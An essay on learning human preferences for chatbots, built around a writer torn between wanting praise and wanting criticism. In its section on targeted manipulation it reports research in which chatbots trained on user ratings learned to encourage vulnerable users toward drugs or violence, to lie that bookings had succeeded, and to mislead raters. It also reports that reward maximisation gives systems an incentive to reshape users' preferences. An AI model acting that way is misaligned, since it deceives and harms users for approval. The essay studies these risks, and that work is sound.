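| Nothing | By fixed habit |

The last three are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, doesn't exclude them. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Once a program describes what she does, adding "and that is what she wants" takes only a line or so more. The first explanation has to specify when her judgement fails and by how much, so it is probably longer.

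Simplicity doesn't separate the first two explanations either. Each is the other with the signs reversed, so their programs have almost the same length. Neither is implausible in this case, since the first describes the writer as she sees herself and the second could describe the writer with the stern teachers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's results about simplicity hold only for programming languages they consider reasonable, and they conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. The first theorem doesn't depend on that restriction or on the conjecture.

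People judge each other's desires all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because such assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake. One might be that people's calm statements about what they want are usually true. Asking the writer doesn't avoid the need for such an assumption, because her reply is one more piece of behaviour. The theorem shows that some normative assumptions are necessary, but not how hard it would be to find good ones.

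### Inference with assumed biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already shown what such assumptions make possible. In its simulations, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

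The researchers' program considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they know, how strongly they discount delayed rewards, whether they foresee their own temptation and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then raises the probability of those who fit it best. If Alice knows the area, the best explanation of her route is that she prefers the café but fails to foresee the pull of doughnuts up close. She must like the café more, because she set off towards it, but not so much more that the doughnut shop couldn't tempt her.

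In another test, a person ate doughnuts on two days out of three and took the detour to the café on the third. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for temptation concluded that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as a random error. Of 50 people shown the same three days, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is too close to an even split to show much agreement.

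People's conclusions also depended on what they knew about the walker. Those who had seen him choose the café twice favoured temptation as the explanation for a later lapse. Those who knew nothing about him gave more weight to ordinary explanations, such as not knowing about a closer doughnut shop.

The writer's equivalent of Beth's detour would be to tell the chatbot not to flatter her. A program like this could infer from that instruction and her later clicks on praise that she wants criticism but finds praise tempting. The clicks alone would give it little evidence of this. The program also couldn't discover an explanation that its designers had left out. If they allow only for lapses towards immediate pleasure, it will misread the second writer, whose mistake lies in her principles.

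Later researchers have tried to relax these assumptions and also found new limits. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores whether a system could learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann welcomed an early attempt at this, which still relies on an assumption because it starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit what an irrational agent does.

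*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that irrationality can help as well as hinder an observer who is working out what someone wants. If Beth were immune to doughnuts, she would walk straight to the café, and her route would show only that she liked it best. Her detour also shows what tempts her, but this helps only an observer who has the right theory of temptation.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents who discount the future in ways that can make them abandon their earlier plans, as present-biased people do. They proved that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out the best policy for it, even if the observer knows how the agent discounts. The result therefore doesn't depend on the outlandish planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

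### Training that finds the susceptible users

The writer's messages often contain clues about which desire is active, and the chatbot could use them, although the argument so far assumes it can't. It could then learn to praise her on some evenings and criticise her on others, which would solve the problem of the misleading average. It would also let training serve whichever desire determines the ratings, separately for each user.

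In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do. In another, users wanted to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking system had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

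Williams and colleagues doubted that most real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so they repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users responding that way. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why 2% is enough. Suppose that sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 40% of susceptible users and 80% of the others, while encouragement earns one from 90% and 10%. These numbers are invented:

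| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80.2% |

If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, the majority's ratings would protect the minority. Once it can tell the two groups apart, it gains a percentage point by treating them differently, and training rewards that gain. The change would barely show up in an average. In the experiment, the original chatbot and the one that had learned to target 2% of users showed no difference on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

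The researchers' countermeasures only partly worked. Adding standard safety data improved the chatbot's scores on the tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot then switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, which is harder to spot.

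The researchers simulated the users and chose how they would respond, so the experiment can't show how common susceptible people are. Some of the chatbot's behaviour may also be peculiar to small models from 2024, though larger models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour. The experiment does show that a chatbot can pick out a rare group without anyone intending it to. Williams and colleagues add that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the chatbot usually has no information about them.

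The simulated therapy users resemble a divided rater in that many real people who say they want a drink also hope somebody will stop them. If the craving determines their rating, training would teach the model to serve the craving, and the data would not record the hope.

A study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, found that training on real people's judgements could teach a model to mislead them about whether its answers were correct. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences could make them misaligned. The GPT-4o update and the thumbs-up clicks that Sharma and colleagues analysed, both described earlier, suggest that real users' approval can create similar incentives.

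Shapira and colleagues also offer a better theoretical account of how the drift begins. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain, they analysed what happens when raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user. If a chatbot's agreeable answers receive a higher reward on average than its other answers, further training will make it more agreeable. This can happen without the chatbot identifying anyone as susceptible. Targeting also requires clues about the individual user, and chatbots that remember past conversations have many more of them than the one in the 2024 experiment.

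## Should the preference a person endorses on reflection win?

If the writer rates answers while she is still enjoying a compliment, training teaches the chatbot to compliment her. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that training treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a superficial preference. An obvious remedy is to give priority to her reflective preference, the one she endorses after careful thought. A developer who knew about her conflict could also follow her momentary preference, weigh the two, or let her decide each time.

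### Four answers to the writer

Following her reflective preference means giving her B, the criticism, which she would be glad of the next morning. But B hurts tonight, and if it hurts so much that she stops writing for a month, she won't endorse that result on reflection either. In a sensible version of this position, she should get the answer she would endorse on reflection for an evening like this one, which might be C, the answer that praises her opening before it mentions the flaw.

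Following her momentary preference means giving her A, which requires no theory of who she really is. She is an adult, the draft is hers, and she has to read the answer. But the developer still partly controls which preference counts by deciding when to ask her.

Weighing both preferences means scoring each answer by each preference and adding the scores. In the earlier example of present bias, A was worth 5 and B was worth 4 to her while she was reading, and they were worth 5 and 8 to her planner. The totals are 10 for A and 12 for B, so she gets B, the criticism. But her planner's scores already include the pleasure of reading A, so the sum counts that pleasure twice and the benefit of B only one and a half times. The result is the same as giving her a milder present bias (β = 0.75 instead of 0.5), and it is hard to see why a developer would want to give her any. Weighing makes more sense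 if her wish for comfort tonight matters in its own right, and not only because of the pleasure she would get.

Letting her decide means asking whether she wants praise, criticism or both. The question may make her pause, which could help, but she will answer it in the mood she is in, so the result will usually be the same as following her momentary preference. The result would be different if she could give a standing instruction in advance, but she might later try to cancel it, as Alice cancelled her own ban on unhealthy food in the earlier example from Carroll and colleagues. Both instructions came from Alice, so leaving the decision to her doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow.

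### The case for reflection

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that any account of how AI may change people's preferences must include meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences). They describe self-control as putting long-term goals ahead of short-term pleasures, and point out that people have views on which should come first and how much should be sacrificed for it. Some people have racist or sexist instincts they wish they didn't have. A system that learned only from their behaviour would serve those instincts.

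The philosopher David Lewis went further in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), arguing that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this definition, Frankfurt's unwilling addict desires the drug without valuing it. But people can value the wrong things out of ignorance, so Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. The writer would have to do more than know the facts; she would have to imagine vividly what it would be like to spend years hearing the truth about her drafts, or years hearing compliments. If she would then want to want the criticism, it is valuable in Lewis's sense.

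Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) has a version closer to advice. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus needn't be thirsty himself to want this. Similarly, a better-informed version of the writer might have no use for encouragement herself but still recommend it, knowing how easily the actual writer gives up.

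Theories like these can correct a considered view that rests on a mistake, which asking people what they endorse can't do. But nobody can observe the ideal conditions, so a developer would have to predict what the writer would want after imagining everything vividly, and could easily mistake their own opinion for hers.

Theories of idealised preferences typically require full information, enough time and freedom from pressure, but Franklin and colleagues also point out that preferring the choices people make under those conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences come out when they are emotional, and there is some evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. If the writer trusts her feelings more than her calm judgements, a developer who defines her real preference as the calm one has overruled her. In a footnote,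 Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. This could apply to a writer who mildly wishes she were tougher but badly needs comfort because her book has just been rejected.

### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic's policy comes closest to giving reflection priority. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". It gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it, and treats the case differently if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities. If a writer had told Claude that she wanted to get better at judging her drafts, Claude would have had a reason not to keep reassuring her.

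According to the same document, Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" without being paternalistic, and should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. So Anthropic's policy is to weigh several things, and reflective endorsement is the test for one of them. The test is also hypothetical, so Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse.

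OpenAI puts more emphasis on choice. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its summary of the 2025 Model Spec, says that its models "should empower users to make their own best decisions", and that they should work out users' goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. The Model Spec lets the assistant push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as how the assistant should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises.

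Neither company would simply give the writer whatever she clicks on, and both would presumably accept answer C. But a written policy doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released when it already had a detailed specification.

### Paternalism and other people's standards

Withholding praise from a writer who wants it sounds paternalistic, but how paternalistic it is depends on how the developer knows what she prefers on reflection. If she has asked the chatbot not to flatter her, it is doing what she asked when it criticises her draft. If she hasn't, the developer is guessing what she would prefer on reflection.

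A developer's guess about which preference a person endorses will often be wrong. Suppose 100 people click on A, and 30 of them wish they hadn't wanted it. A developer who gives everyone B does what those 30 would endorse but overrides the 70 who were content with their choice. Ratings alone don't show whether the number is 30 or 3. So a writer's standing request not to be praised is a much better reason to withhold praise than a theory about people who like praise.

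The second writer's request may be sincere but not entirely her own. Because she had stern teachers, she would ask for the harsh comments that stop her from writing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that oppressive social norms can shape people's preferences in ways that seem to go against their interests. Considered views may be more exposed to this than impulses, because people usually form them in words, often words they learned from parents, teachers or a church. In the classic case, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape slavery because he was taught that it was wrong. An Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapist might suspect that such a view came from a controlling part of the person.

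Lewis could reply that the second writer hasn't reflected under the right conditions. If she vividly imagined ten years of harsh comments and an unfinished book, she might stop wanting to want such comments. This reply defends ideal reflection well, but it doesn't help a developer who has only her actual request. Overriding that request because she would withdraw it under better conditions is at least as paternalistic as overriding her click.

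The second writer can change her mind, so a chatbot that follows her request and notices that she has written nothing for weeks could tell her so and ask whether she still wants the same kind of comments. This would give her information relevant to her reflective preference without replacing that preference with the chatbot's own.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists have had a similar argument about how to help people whose own choices conflict. One approach is to work out what someone would choose if she made no errors of reasoning, attention or self-control, and to treat that as her real preference. Critics call this preference purification.

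Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized it in "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016). They argued that it pictures a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person chooses. They found no support for this picture in psychology, which explains both sensible and foolish choices by the same mental processes.

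Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, depending on which comes first on the counter. Infante and colleagues ask what she would choose with unlimited powers of reasoning, attention and self-control. Neither is the more logical choice. She might still want whichever one caught her eye, without being mistaken about either. If so, there is no hidden preference to recover by correcting errors.

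Unlike the cafeteria customer, the writer objects to her own behaviour and calls her click on A a lapse. A developer can side with her complaint without supposing that she has a perfectly rational self inside her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman similarly replied to the economists' critics that we can correct a person's mistakes without believing in an inner agent who never makes any.

But the criticism still limits what a developer can learn from a person's reflection. The writer may have a firm view about flattery but none about whether her chatbot should mention three flaws or five, or start with the worst one. If a developer asks her to think harder, she will probably come up with an answer, but there is no reason to assume she held that view before she was asked. Her reflective preferences may cover only a small part of what a chatbot has to decide.

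In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden instead proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever people choose to do with them. He has in mind a person who treats all her choices as her own, including those she later reverses. This fits the willing rater well but the writer badly, because the writer might prefer a chatbot that didn't offer her praise at all.

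### Counting only the choices that never conflict

In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that doesn't require a view about which of the writer's choices express her true self. B is unambiguously better for her than A if she never chooses A when B is available. This must hold for every menu that includes both answers, and under every condition that affects her choice without changing the options, such as the time of day or the order on the screen.

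An analyst may leave out a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood what she was choosing. Bernheim and Rangel's example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. They know that traffic comes from the right, and stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be run over. The writer, however, has read both answers and knows about the flaw in her draft, so all her clicks count under this rule.

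She prefers B the day before and A while she is reading, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. If A again gives her 5 units of pleasure at once and she gives later benefits half weight, she chooses B the day before if its benefit is more than 5, but while reading she chooses it only if the benefit is more than 10. The criterion therefore ranks neither option higher when B's benefit is between 5 and 10. If she has a milder bias and gives later benefits a weight of 0.85, the range shrinks to between 5 and about 5.9, so the criterion works best for people with little conflict.

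Ordinary inconsistency causes the same problem. In the kidney study, for example, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. If these departures are independent and an analyst can't show that they were misunderstandings, here is how often the criterion would fail to rank the two patients:

| Answers from each person | Departures 6% of the time | Departures 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
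| 2 | 11% | 32% |
| 5 | 27% | 67% |
| 10 | 46% | 89% |

More data makes this worse, because a single departure removes a ranking. An analyst could relax the rule to ignore rare departures, but would then have to decide which departures count as rare, including whether the writer's wish for criticism on three evenings in ten does.

The criterion is still useful where it settles a choice. If the writer never picks D, the answer that harshly criticizes her draft, when B is available, a chatbot can rule out D for her without any theory of her desires. But the chatbot has to answer her tonight, and the criterion doesn't settle whether it should choose A or B.

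### When the system changes what people endorse

All of this assumes that the writer's preferences don't change while the chatbot tries to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a person is always in some cognitive state θ, which includes her beliefs, her emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good according to one state and terrible according to another. The AI system's actions can change her state.

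In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At present, Bob would hate this and would want the system never to do it, even if he later became a believer. If he did become one, he would want the system to continue. His reaction to the first exposure scores −100 and his reaction to each later one scores +100, so the total is positive after three exposures. A system that maximises this total over more than two steps will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist.

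Endorsement doesn't protect the writer from something similar. Suppose she gives a candid chatbot an average of 4 points a day. A flattering chatbot would get only 3 a day at first, because part of her objects to it. After 60 days of flattery, though, she stops wanting criticism, is glad that she has stopped, and gives it 5 points a day:

| Total after | Candid chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
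| 90 days | 360 | 330 |
| 120 days | 480 | 480 |
| 365 days | 1,460 | 1,705 |

Over a year, flattery scores higher. By then she willingly rates praise highly, and if a developer asked what she endorsed on reflection, she would sincerely say praise. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting in which a person can switch permanently from one reward function to another. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch than it could be without it, a system that maximises reward over a long enough period will always have an incentive to cause the switch.

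A shorter period doesn't reliably solve this. It removes the incentive for influence that takes months to pay off, but it also hides long-term costs. Clickbait gets an immediate reaction but gradually wears away people's trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system that can change people. Applied to the writer, they look like this:

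| Whose view decides | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment (real-time reward) | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end (final reward) | It allows any influence that she ends up approving of |
| Hers at the start (initial reward) | It locks in early mistakes and may push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Those she would have developed without the system (natural shifts) | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
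| Hers at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged (constrained real-time reward) | It often allows only inaction |
| Her next reaction alone (myopic reward) | It still rewards quick influence and makes the system less capable |
| One view that someone has picked as correct (privileged reward) | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can move her away from it |
| All the views she could come to hold, each of which must find the system at least as good as its absence (ParetoUD) | It often allows only inaction |

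According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary RLHF resembles the final-reward standard because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. RLHF also has something in common with the initial-reward standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the preferences used in training as a static snapshot that doesn't update as users and the world change.

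The initial-reward standard can lead a system to change people, even though the system gets no credit for winning their approval later. Carroll and colleagues explain this with Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will dislike it once he does. By his original preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him at it, even though he will then object every day.

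A rule that reflection always wins belongs under privileged reward, since someone has decided in advance which view is correct. Carroll and colleagues also put Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" there, a 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. They accept this standard when the chosen view leads to good behaviour, but argue that it is hard to choose one for complex cases and that Derek's problem can arise again. For example, the writer might, on reflection, endorse a regime of severe criticism and become someone who hates writing under it.

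The last standard in the table is their own proposal, and it sometimes gives an attractive answer. Suppose these are the writer's values for each answer, compared with having no chatbot:

| | No chatbot | A (praise) | B (criticism) | C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the evening | 0 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| The next morning | 0 | −2 | 8 | 4 |

She objects to A in the morning and to B in the evening, so the standard allows only C. But if any mention of the flaw hurt her so much in the evening that C scored −1, the standard would allow only a chatbot that gave her no answer. The standard therefore lets the system do less for people who are more divided.

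No one can tell from the numbers alone which changes are harmful. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers in Bob's case also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Similarly, the first writer's table would fit the second writer if a patient chatbot spent two months helping her accept encouragement without shame. She would resist at first and be grateful afterwards. Most people would regard this as help and the first writer's case as manipulation, although the scores are identical.

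Franklin and colleagues suggest that the difference might lie in what they call preference-change preferences. These concern how people come to want things, as distinct from what they want to want. The writer might not mind learning to enjoy praise if it happened because her work had improved or a friend had persuaded her. She could still object to a chatbot wearing down her standards because that raised its ratings. So her endorsement counts for more if she would also endorse how she came by it, and if she formed it before the system had much chance to influence her. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that can change her preferences could also change her views about which ways of changing them are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't directly represent preferences about moving from one state to another.

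Friends and teachers do an acceptable job of helping people who change, without a theory of whose standpoint is correct. Carroll and colleagues think AI assistants might be able to do the same.

### Why does the rating count?

The four positions treat every rating as a guide to what the rater wants. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers use annotators' ratings for at least three purposes, often without saying which. This distinction bears on the question about reflection because a rater's inner conflict matters for only some of these purposes.

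On the extension model, annotators apply the developers' own judgements to cases that the developers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, writing that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. They screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. On this model, an annotator who craves praise but wishes he didn't should ignore both desires when he rates the writer's two answers and pick the one the developers would pick.

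On the evidence model, a rating is evidence about some fact. Coyne distinguishes facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, such as the right dose of a medicine, from facts about what a community believes or prefers. If the question is whether criticism B correctly identifies a flaw, a rater's calm judgement is usually better evidence than her reaction in a weak moment. If the question is which answer people enjoy, the developer wants to know her momentary preference, and if the question is what people endorse, the developer should ask them that.

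Ratings give developers a reason to act, under the authority model, because of who the raters are, much as a legislature's vote does. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has this authority. A group may have it if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developers have agreed to be bound by it. Citizens' votes count even if they later regret them, so this model doesn't obviously require reflective preferences, though the possibility of regret is a reason to give the group time to think.

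Coyne is writing about annotators, but the writer is a user who represents nobody else. Still, she has a kind of authority that an annotator lacks, because the draft and the evening are hers. That is a reason to let her decide how the chatbot talks to her. A developer who adds her click to a common reward model is using it to decide how the chatbot talks to millions of other people, which her authority doesn't justify. For the common model, her click is at most evidence about what users like.

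Instructions to raters often don't specify what the ratings are for. OpenAI's researchers asked annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. He expects the result to be a jumble of all three. A rater with conflicting desires must also decide whether "helpful" means what comforts her or what she would thank the chatbot for next week.

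Coyne recommends splitting ratings by subject and using whichever model suits each one. He would let developers settle questions of tone, for example, but give a representative group authority over whether a chatbot takes sides in political controversies. He also warns against presenting one model as another. A company that chose what to ask, when to ask it and what to do with the answers can't blame its users for flattery by pointing out that they liked it.

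### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against making preferences the target of AI alignment. In their view, people's preferences come from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those values and reasons and has no special claim to be satisfied. Favoring the better-informed preference resolves only some conflicts. If the writer's preference changes because she learns about the flaw in her draft, the later preference is better informed. But if she drifts from ambition to contentment over ten years, or adapts to an addictive environment, neither preference need be better informed or more rational, and choosing between them requires a further standard.

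They propose that the system's role should set the standard. A narrow tool should meet the criteria for its task, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They think much of RLHF already works this way, even though its users don't describe it like that. When annotators judge how well an answer follows instructions, they are judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, not necessarily reporting what they personally want.

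According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants or treat a hard choice as if it had an obvious answer. It can put her values ahead of her immediate requests. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it respects the interests of other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate the standards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) draws on their argument and concludes more cautiously that standards suited to a role may override preferences in some circumstances.

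The role-based standard works well for the writer if the chatbot's role is clear. A good editor tactfully mentions the flaw, whatever the writer craves, because hiding it would be failing at the job. The editor doesn't need to know whether the writer has a second-order volition. An editor would also tell the willing rater about the flaw, although she is happy to want praise, so the standard gives a different answer in her case from a rule that reflection always wins. The role needs to be clear because a good friend might wait until the weekend to mention the flaw.

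But a general chatbot acts as both editor and friend to the same person, sometimes within one conversation. The writer may then be conflicted about which role she wants it to play tonight. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't resolve this, because a good assistant respects both her values and her choices, and here the two conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the question about reflection by allowing values to take priority over immediate requests, but they still need to explain when that should happen.

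*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a different objection. It agrees that AI shouldn't simply match preferences, but argues that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards, which the procedure would then seem to endorse. If most of the negotiators had the same schooling as the second writer's teachers, they might agree that a good assistant is a harsh one. The paper proposes a floor of objective requirements that no negotiation could lower, and accepts that this would rule out a great many preferences that people actually have. Such a floor might forbid a chatbot to drive the second writer to despair, but it would not settle whether the first writer should get A, B or C, since all three could be well above it.

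## How can ratings be collected and used without losing the conflict?

Whichever of the writer's preferences should take priority, developers can act on it only if the data include it. Her click on A doesn't show that she wishes she wanted criticism. Filtering out inconsistent raters might discard all her ratings. A reward model that predicts a range of scores can show that something hidden affects her ratings, but not which preference she endorses. Developers could instead ask her a different question, ask her later, ask for her reasons, or take instructions from her in advance. They could also limit how they use her answers in training.

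### Asking what people want to want

The easiest thing to change is the question raters are asked. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and had them score each article on two questions, "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then built a model for each question, which used a person's reactions to 42 of the articles to predict that person's scores for the other ten.

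The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Some received the article that the first model predicted they would actually most want to read. Others received the one that the second model predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a control group received a random article. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

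| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal-preference recommendations were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it, so the scores don't come only from people who found it appealing.

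This is good evidence that the two questions measure different preferences and that a model can learn both, but weaker evidence that people were better off. When people were offered a choice between their supposed ideal article and a random one from a set of ten, 60% chose the random one. Feeling "better off" is also close in meaning to ideally wanting to read something, and nobody checked whether the finance tips improved anyone's finances.

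The word "ideally" doesn't quite capture a second-order desire either. Someone might ideally want to read a long report because she wishes she had a free afternoon, not because she wishes she had different tastes. A form could ask the writer directly whether she wishes she had wanted the other answer. This question would favour the desire she endorses at the time. But the second writer, whose stern teachers taught her to distrust praise, would sincerely ask for the harsh comments that stop her from writing.

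People's considered answers can also be biased. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected about twenty tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. Half were those Twitter's algorithm would have shown them first, based on predicted engagement. The rest were the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the latest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political choices less (by 0.18).

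The researchers then simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The simulated timeline contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side. A writer who could choose her comments this way might remove the flattery, but also every comment from readers who dislike her genre.

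The pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had chosen half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the simulated timeline had much less hostility and didn't show users more of their own side. The researchers got this improvement by adding their own view that hostility is bad to what the users had asked for.

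### Asking after the consequences

Another approach is to wait until the rater knows how things turned out. Real outcomes can take months, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating them. Their main example is a chatbot that helps people shop:

1. A simulated customer needs something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products.
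2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. An evaluator compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out.
5. Developers train the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

The evaluator could be a person, but this study used a language model for this role too. The model produced 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

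A chatbot can earn higher ratings by raising customers' hopes if they rate it before they know the outcome. Having customers rate it in hindsight, after they see a simulated outcome, removes this incentive because that outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by lying about a product such as a television.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, talked to one of two chatbots and decided what to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

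| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price. A company that collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot.

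The improvement comes from correcting ignorance. Liang and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed and that her immediate rating goes wrong because she has false beliefs about the world. Suppose a writer values praise at 5 if her draft is sound and −5 if it has a serious flaw, and values criticism at 3 either way. If she thinks a flaw is only 10% likely, she values praise at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 and picks it. If a simulation then shows her an editor rejecting the draft because of the flaw, she values praise at −5 and picks criticism.

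The writer with answers A and B already knows about the flaw, so the simulation has no false belief to correct. The experiment couldn't have included anyone with her conflict, because the researchers assigned the requirements, such as an 8K television, and people don't wish they could stop wanting something they were only told to shop for.

A simulation might still affect her rating. Watching an editor turn down her book could make her ambition more vivid, and the pleasure of the compliment would have had time to fade. But the simulation would work by changing which desire is active, and which one would depend on the simulation chosen. A different simulation could show her giving up the book after a month of harsh comments. Predicting a writing career is also much harder than checking a television's resolution. And if the simulation covered enough time for flattery to change her standards,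 she might look back and approve of the flattery.

### Asking for reasons and values

A rater who gives reasons provides more information than one who only clicks on an answer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) of the Meaning Alignment Institute go further and propose comparing values instead of answers. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing, and believes that paying attention to is part of living well. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, checking that it is open is only a means, but looking for a place where the two of you can talk intimately expresses a value.

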